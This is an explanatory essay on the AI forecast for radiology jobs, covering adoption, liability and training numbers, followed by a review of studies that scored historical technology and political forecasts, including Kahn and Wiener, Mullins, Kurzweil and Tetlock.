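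The precedent is good evidence that demand can grow enough to absorb a large gain in productivity, but weaker evidence that faster reading caused the growth, because scanners also got faster in those years.

Elastic demand also doesn't explain much of what has happened since 2016. AI would first have to make scans noticeably cheaper or quicker to increase their number in this way, and it has not yet made the specialty substantially more productive, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026). Elastic demand is therefore mainly a reason to expect radiologists to keep their jobs if AI does speed up their work.

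Much of the remaining growth probably comes from doctors ordering more scans per patient, and more complex ones. Whole-body CT for accident victims was once rare and is now common. Some of these scans are unnecessary, and the American College of Radiology calls inappropriate imaging "pervasive". More Americans also have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act.

### Why AI has saved so little time

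An ageing population and elastic demand raise the number of scans. The other proposed causes explain why AI hasn't reduced the time radiologists spend on each scan.

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. One investigation estimated that 48% of American radiologists were using AI in 2024, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still puts the share at roughly half in 2026. Many tools don't save time either. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that programs that flag possible findings can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check which flags are false.

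Tools that take over a tedious task do better. A Mayo Clinic program saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*. Rad AI co-founder Jeff Chang says the company's software, which writes the conclusions of reports, saves close to an hour per shift. Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies on a night shift, and at that rate the software would save about 20 seconds a study.

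The much larger saving in the Swedish mammography trial came from dropping the second of two readings. That saving is generally not available in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

Legal liability discourages hospitals from letting software read scans without a doctor. Diagnostic mistakes account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry more about software than about doctors because one software fault could harm many patients. Mousa quotes standard contract language that covers only scans a licensed physician has reviewed. One insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

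Regulators also require more of programs that work without a doctor. The maker has to show that the program will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous programs with clearance, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It must stop and refer the patient if glare or poor focus spoils the picture.

Payment rules may matter most. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that let AI report alone would lose the fee. Payment also strongly affected the use of mammography software. In 2001, Medicare began paying an extra $7 for each screening mammogram read with the software, and by 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms, although large studies found that it did not help. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026)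 reports that MedScout, a company that sells market data, found that payment also decides which of today's AI tools spread, and that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more scans rather than to replace them.

Hospitals wanted more radiologists than before because the number of scans grew and more radiologists left. Liability, regulation and payment rules explain why hospitals haven't replaced radiologists with software, but not why demand rose.

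### Hinton's explanation in 2026

Hinton called his forecast "a bad prediction" in the June 2026 interview with Big Technology. One reason he gave was that demand for health care is elastic. The radiologist's reading is a significant part of the cost of a scan, so AI that speeds it up makes scans cheaper, and people have more of them.

The price effect is probably too small to explain the rise on its own. Suppose the radiologist's fee is a quarter of the cost of a scan. If AI cuts the fee by a third, the scan gets about 8% cheaper. The number of scans would then have to grow by half to keep the same number of radiologists reading, so each 1% off the price would have to bring in about 6% more scans (a demand elasticity of about 6). Insured patients pay little of the price directly anyway. Shorter waits, which Mousa emphasises, are a more plausible explanation.

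Hinton's second reason was that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He said he had based his picture of the profession on a former student with a medical degree who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job in which he only interpreted scans. In effect, he had assumed the case in the bottom row of the table above, where reading scans is the whole job. Under that assumption, his advice follows from his forecast.

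He also played down the occasion, recalling it as "just a lecture at a hospital" rather than a conference panel.

Hinton still thinks he was right about the direction, though he accepted that he had been "way early". He expects AI eventually to read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few very tricky ones. Asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure, so he now defends only the forecast about reading scans. His advice implied that demand for radiologists would fall, but so far it has risen.

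His forecast about reading is plausible, given how much the best systems improved between 2021 and 2026, but he no longer attaches a date to it, so it can't be proven wrong. The forecast also weakens his point about elastic demand, because more scans mean more work for radiologists only while radiologists help to read them. If AI reads nearly all of them, extra scans will add only to radiologists' other tasks.

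### What following the advice would have done

Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, and often for another year in a subspecialty. A doctor who won a place in the Match of March 2017, the first after Hinton's remark, would have finished in 2022. If American hospitals had stopped offering places from that round on, the supply of new radiologists would not have changed for five years, because those already in training would have kept qualifying.

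After that, the losses would have built up quickly. Hospitals filled roughly 1,100 diagnostic places a year in those rounds, so by the end of 2026 the country would have been short of about 5,500 radiologists, or a seventh of the 2022 workforce. Hospitals could have closed some of the gap by recruiting abroad or persuading older radiologists to stay, but about a third of radiologists were already over 55.

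The mistake would also have been slow to repair. If hospitals had waited for Hinton's ten-year date to pass in October 2026 and then reopened the training places, the next Match would have been in March 2027, and the radiologists it placed would have qualified in 2032. By then more than 11,000 radiologists would have been missing. Even now hospitals find it hard to add places, because Congress capped the number that Medicare pays for at the 1996 level.

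Training radiologists whom AI then made redundant would also have done harm, especially to the doctors who had spent five years on it. But hospitals could have corrected that mistake gradually by cutting training places as the need fell, and they could have found other medical work for some of the surplus doctors. Because a shortage would have been so much worse, stopping training completely made sense only for someone almost certain of both the forecast and its date.

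### Did the forecast put students off?

Interest in radiology was already recovering from a slump when Hinton spoke. Hospitals filled 86.3% of second-year places, the kind that most diagnostic trainees take, in 2015 and 96.4% in 2016. But surveys suggest that fear of AI deterred some students. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* later reported a survey by Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee in which one in six American medical students said they had decided against radiology as their first choice because of AI. An earlier survey of students at all 17 Canadian medical schools also found some who were avoiding the specialty for that reason.

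The worry seems to have eased, at least in Canada. RT Medical describes a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents in which only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice and 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

Application numbers are better evidence than what students said. In 2016, 1,360 people applied for second-year places in diagnostic radiology. By 2023, seven years after the most famous warning against the career, applications had risen by almost half, to 2,014. They have since dropped to 1,741. Francis Deng, a radiologist and former board member of the Match, thinks uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason for the drop, along with the economics of the specialty.

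Diagnostic radiology had 15.5% fewer applicants for the 2026 round than for 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2%, so a general decline in applications doesn't explain the drop. The timing fits the arrival of chatbots better than it fits Hinton's remark, though neither link is proven.

Fear of AI may have changed who became a radiologist, but so far it has had little effect on how many did, because there are still more applicants than places. APDR forecast that the 2026 round would have 1,255 to 1,280 diagnostic places, with 30 to 40 left empty. The round had 1,268, including a few reserved for doctors with earlier training, and 30 were left empty. The effect on numbers could grow if applications keep falling while hospitals add places.

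### Late or false?

The best argument for Hinton's 2016 forecast is that hospital leaders have started to say the same thing openly. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that if regulators allowed it, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He wants AI to read screening mammograms first and radiologists to check only those it finds abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. The head of a small Brooklyn hospital called the idea a game-changer. Because radiologists' pay is high, the shortage that seems to refute Hinton also gives hospitals more reason to replace them with AI.

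David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, told the same panel that when its AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few women have breast cancer at any one time. In the Swedish trial, about 70 women in 10,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or before the next round, so a program that cleared everyone would have been right more than 99% of the time. Lubarsky's figure also leaves out how many healthy women the AI recalls. He later said that people had misrepresented him and that he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*.

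Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that having AI alone read scans would immediately lead to harm and deaths. Radiologists have an interest in saying so, just as hospital chiefs have an interest in cutting costs. Suhail's prediction is too sweeping for clearly normal scans, which software in Europe already has permission to report on its own. It is more persuasive as an objection to replacing Katz's "great deal of radiologists", because mammograms and simple X-rays are only part of their work.

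The American College of Radiology's policy institute projects that if the number of training places stays the same, the number of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055. That is about as fast as the projected growth in scans, so the shortage would persist. Projected growth in radiologists ranges from 20.9% to 29.2%, depending on how many leave the profession, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Some radiologists doubt that anyone can project a workforce 30 years ahead.

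Whether hospitals have too few or too many radiologists depends on how long each scan takes them. If hospitals have a tenth fewer radiologists than they need, and supply and demand then grow at the same pace, AI would close the gap by saving a tenth of radiologists' time per scan. Larger savings would create a surplus unless doctors ordered even more scans. A student who wins a training place in 2027 will qualify in 2032 and could work into the 2060s, so a forecast that was wrong for 2026 may still matter to that student.

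## How often large collections of forecasts came true

People remember Hubbert, Ehrlich and Hinton because their forecasts were striking, so their cases can't show how often forecasts come true. Several researchers have tried to find out by scoring every entry in lists of old forecasts. In most of their results, between a third and three-quarters of the forecasts came true. One strict scorer put the figure at 10% or less for several well-known futurists. Much of this variation comes from what each scorer counted as correct.

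### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities score the list.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how the forecasts were scored. Each judge rated each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good forecast that had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. Albright averaged the ratings and counted an innovation as a hit if the average was 2 or lower. This rule is demanding, because an innovation that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from the eighth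 averaged 2.125 and did not count as a hit.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. Those the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. They gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation and using nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication passed, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

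### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45% is a bad result depends partly on how many of their forecasts Kahn and Wiener expected to come true. They wrote that for each innovation one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would arrive, they were very overconfident. Even untrained people answering quiz questions do better, getting 70–80% right when they say they are 90% sure. But Kahn and Wiener may only have meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a good chance of arriving, which Muehlhauser suggests could mean a chance of 65–90% each. Even then, they should have expected between 59 and 86 of those to arrive, which is more than did.

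Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second, shorter list in the book. Kahn and Wiener called its 25 innovations "substantially less likely" and described them as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the shorter one, they must have given each of the 100 innovations on the main list a chance above 83%.

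This is a lot to infer from a loose remark about betting, and Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book does not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they did call the 100 innovations very likely, and fewer than half came true. They were overconfident on either reading, though how overconfident is uncertain.

### Adding a test of timing

Albright's judges asked whether an event had happened by 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also checked whether events happened when forecasters said they would. They scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. An event could miss its due date by up to 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between making the forecast and the due date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was therefore correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003.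 About 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were correct, but only 14% of those with longer horizons.

Carie Mullins, a member of the same team, later carried out the study commissioned by Open Philanthropy that marked a correct forecast about antennas as 13 years off. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, all made for ten or more years ahead. Her team could check 435 of them and judged 152 of those (35%) correct. The documents included space agency plans, United Nations population studies and *The Year 2000*, which got 12 of 32 forecasts right.

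Mullins calculated that a random guesser would be right 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. Her test doesn't support this, because it could only detect methods that were worse than guessing. Forecasts drawn from expert opinion passed even though 10 of 58, or 17%, came true. Trend analysis, computer models and scenarios did clearly beat 21%.

Open Philanthropy itself points out another problem with the comparison. The random guesser picks dates, but some forecasts have no date to guess. One said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another said that the population would still be below seven billion.

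The success rates for single documents also need careful interpretation. Mullins's table lists 6.7% for the IPCC's 1990 report, but it also lists 4 hits out of 15, which is 27%. Even the corrected figure makes the report look poor, although its projection of global warming passed both tests that Hausfather and colleagues applied. The 67% for *The Limits to Growth* is based on only three forecasts.

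### Forecasts of the weapons of 2020

The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the ground weapons of 2020, taken from a magazine article, a think tank's report, an academic book, an Army planning project and a war novel by an intelligence officer.

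Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, each judging only those in fields they knew. A forecast counted as true if someone in any country had a system that had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts scored at least 0.5.

Kott and Perconti prepared the list in ways that affected the result. They dropped statements that were too vague to judge. They also removed the forecasters' hedges, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which made some authors look more confident than they had been. The list also includes opposing forecasts. Two authors expected aircraft to carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while another wrote that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. At least one of these forecasts had to be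 wrong, and a cautious author could be counted as correct for denying what a bolder one had forecast.

Kott and Perconti also did not count the technologies that nobody on their list had foreseen. They note that failing to foresee a technology can be as serious for an army as a false forecast.

### Why 76% and 14% can't be compared

Kott and Perconti's score is more than five times the rate that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. Much of the gap could come from the rules for judging whether a forecast came true. For example, a forecast made in 1990 of a new weapon for 2020 has a horizon of 30 years, so the 30% rule allows an error of nine years either way.

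| The weapon first works in | Under the 30% rule | Under Kott and Perconti's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Miss | Hit |
| 2015 | Hit | Hit |
| 2025 | Hit | Miss, or partial credit |

A forecaster who predicted a weapon for 2020 that appeared in 2005 was badly wrong about the date, but would still have helped an army decide which research to fund. Kott and Perconti cared about research funding, so their rule suits their purpose, though it would not suit a company deciding when to build a factory.

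The studies also differ in how hard the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%, which is close to Kott and Perconti's own 76%. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty. Tossing a coin could not get 72% of Mullins's forecasts right, because most of them needed a date or a quantity.

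### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the common objection that people who try to predict the distant future are nearly always wrong. He had a stake in the answer because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He asked Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Choosing writers who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions avoided the worst of the selection bias.

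Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three men's nonfiction and none of their fiction. They scored each forecast as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the totals for forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out the last group | Hit rate on difficult forecasts |
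|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (21 forecasts) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (24 forecasts) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (17 forecasts) |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were hardly forecasts, such as that there would be no time travel. He wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

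Karnofsky called the overall record "fine" and singled out Asimov as impressive. Leech (2022) is slightly less positive in Arb's own summary, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, saying that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky accepts that he has no benchmark for "fine" and that others might judge differently. The difficulty ratings are the closest thing to a benchmark, but the raters knew how the future had turned out, and it is hard to judge fairly in hindsight how surprising a phone with a screen would have seemed in 1964.

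He also draws a different lesson from Kahn and Wiener than Muehlhauser does. He thinks past forecasters often got 40–50% of their interesting forecasts right but looked foolish because they claimed near certainty. Their overconfidence was a fault, but it doesn't prove that they knew nothing.

### Luu's stricter count

Dan Luu, who writes essays about technology, reached a much harsher verdict. Luu took the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their forecasts as written. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score.

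Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to advance ever faster, is the best case for comparing scorers because so many people have scored his forecasts. Peter Diamandis, his co-founder at Singularity University, credited him with 86% accuracy. Volunteers from the website Less Wrong rated his 1999 forecasts for 2009 and 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false.

| Scorer | Forecasts | Result |
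|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | 147 since the 1990s | 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" |
| Less Wrong volunteers | For 2009 | About as many true as false |
| Less Wrong volunteers | For 2019 | False outnumber true by almost 3 to 1 |
| Luu, from the volunteers' average ratings | The same forecasts for 2019 | 3 of 105 true |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited | 4 of 59 true |

The volunteers and Luu disagreed mainly about partial success. In the volunteers' totals, as Karnofsky reads them, "weakly true" counts as true, while Luu counts only forecasts that were true as written. Scores also depend on whether the scorer enforces the forecast's date. Kurzweil expected machines to turn speech into text for deaf people by the early 2000s, and Luu marked this wrong because such machines worked very poorly even in 2010. Phones now do this routinely, so a scorer who ignored the date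 would count the forecast as true.

Luu makes two main objections to Karnofsky's figures for the science-fiction writers. The first is that near misses should count as misses. Across all three writers, Arb counted 171 forecasts right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or nearly right. The hit rate is 44% if the last group is left out and 37% if all of it is counted as wrong, so this choice makes only a modest difference.

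Luu's second objection is that some of Arb's hits were not forecasts. In one, Asimov asked a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Others were only claims that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would become somewhat more important. If a third of the 171 hits were like this, excluding them would lower the rate to 114 out of 401, or 28%.

That is still about three times the best score among Luu's futurists, and Luu agrees that the three writers did significantly better. So most of the remaining gap probably comes from Luu's stricter reading of each sentence and from the people he chose. Professional futurists may really be worse at forecasting than novelists, perhaps because they sell bold forecasts.

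Luu also accuses Karnofsky of settling every doubtful choice in favor of his argument about AI. The complaint has some force, because Karnofsky used the success rates of vague remarks by Asimov and Clarke to support trust in much more precise modern forecasts. But his figures do answer the objection he set out to test. They show that people who thought fairly casually about the distant future got a substantial share of their forecasts right, including some that were far from obvious. Luu's scores are a better guide for someone who has to act on one particular forecast by a particular date.

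### Scoring with language models

Arb's work took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for other writers would take a lot of labour. In 2025 Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, tried to get language models to do part of it. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave them a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to find the forecasts and score them on Arb's scale.

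Arb had found 14 forecasts in the article. The model found ten of them and gave seven of those the same score as Arb. It missed four, including Asimov's forecast of a return to the Moon "in force", perhaps because it had merged some forecasts about space into one. Across repeated runs on the same text, the older of the two models Spicer tried found between 6 and 17 forecasts, and the newer one between 12 and 17.

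Ten forecasts are too few to show much. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is partly a result of those changes. Today's models are far stronger and would probably find the forecasts more reliably, but someone still has to specify whether a near miss counts. A model could save effort by applying both Luu's rules and Karnofsky's to the same list, which nobody has yet done by hand.

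### Experts who gave probabilities

None of these collections can show how well calibrated the forecasters were, because they gave no probabilities. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts asked for them. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. One question was whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. An expert who put seven points on the middle outcome was in effect giving it a 70% chance.

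The accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell only slightly between short-range and longer-range forecasts. On forecasts for one or two years ahead, their probabilities missed the true frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. On longer ones, mostly three to five years, the average miss was about 16 points. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones weakened more. They predicted only about 16% of the variation in outcomes over the short term and 13% over the longer term. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and people often quote this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but the drop in these scores is much smaller.

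Expertise in a subject helped forecasters very little. Specialists did about as well as experts from other fields, and were slightly less well calibrated on the longer-term questions.

Some of Tetlock's questions ran for 10 or 25 years, and most of those had not come due when he published his main results in 2005. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 on subjects that change slowly, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter forecasts.

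Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions favour forecasters. Borders seldom move, so a high hit rate would be weak evidence of skill. The study can still show whether specialists assigned higher risks to the right countries, and on nuclear weapons they did.

Tetlock's later tournaments covered much shorter periods, but they show how much forecasters differ. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of 50%. The best performers, whom he calls superforecasters, did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year out as four months out. This hints that good forecasters' accuracy might also fade slowly over longer periods, though nobody can tell from questions that lasted about a year.

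In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together superforecasters and subject experts to estimate the probabilities of events up to the end of the century. When the institute scored the first questions to come due, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, as the IEA had with solar power. The AI questions all depended on the same few years of research, so the misses are not independent.

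### What went with accuracy

The most consistent result is that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti's judges gave forecasts about sensors an average score of 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, but gave forecasts about weapons fired at targets in plain sight only 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain why.

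Albright has a plausible explanation. By 1967 computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what it would make possible. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. The same reasoning would have worked for solar power in 2010, but it fails where there is no such trend. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a full year within ten years. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, according to Luu, and it was not speeding up.

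Outside technology, population is one of the easier subjects to forecast and the economy is the hardest. In Mullins's study, 56 of 135 forecasts about population came true, compared with 17 of 91 about the economy. Most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are already alive, while economic growth can change within months.

Studies disagree about whether forecasts come true less often the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, but Mullins found none, with hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Both studies used the same timing rule, but technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead scored 14% in Fye's study, while those for ten years or more scored 37% in Mullins's. The studies used different documents, and Muehlhauser had picked the ones Mullins used for their seriousness, so the quality of the work may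 matter more than the number of years. The rule also hides some of the effect of time, because it counts a ten-year forecast as a hit if it is off by up to three years, and a 30-year forecast if it is off by up to nine.

Method seems to matter too, but less clearly than the totals suggest.

| Method, in Mullins's study | Documents | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numbers | 3 | 38 of 80 | 48% |
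| Describing trends in words | 1 | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Computer models | 5 | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 4 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Nearly all the expert opinion comes from a single report that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, the source of the vague forecasts about weather and data storage. It forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although armies had used the bazooka since 1942. A poor result for this report is weak evidence about asking experts in general. The three documents that extended numerical trends varied just as widely in accuracy, from 19 hits out of 28 for a NASA study to 2 out of 10 for one on agriculture.

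Fye and colleagues found that experts produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while numerical methods were best at predicting the timing. A scoring rule that requires the right date therefore favours numerical methods, and a rule like Kott and Perconti's favours experts.

Both Fye and Mullins also report that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. That balance is probably an illusion, because they could measure errors in years only for events that had happened. Mullins had dates for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis. Some of the rest never had a date to miss, but the average also leaves out events that were forecast for, say, 1990 and still haven't happened, which are the clearest cases of forecasts that were too early.

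Precisely worded forecasts were not reliably more accurate. Mullins's team recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed, and several of the documents with the lowest hit rates needed little.

Forecasters who make precise predictions can also have a perfect record if they choose easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Luu contrasts with the futurists, makes exactly worded bets and reports that he has won all 23 that have been settled. He mostly waits for someone to say something extreme and bets against it. Even so, he needed some luck to win his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, since Britain left on 31 January that year.
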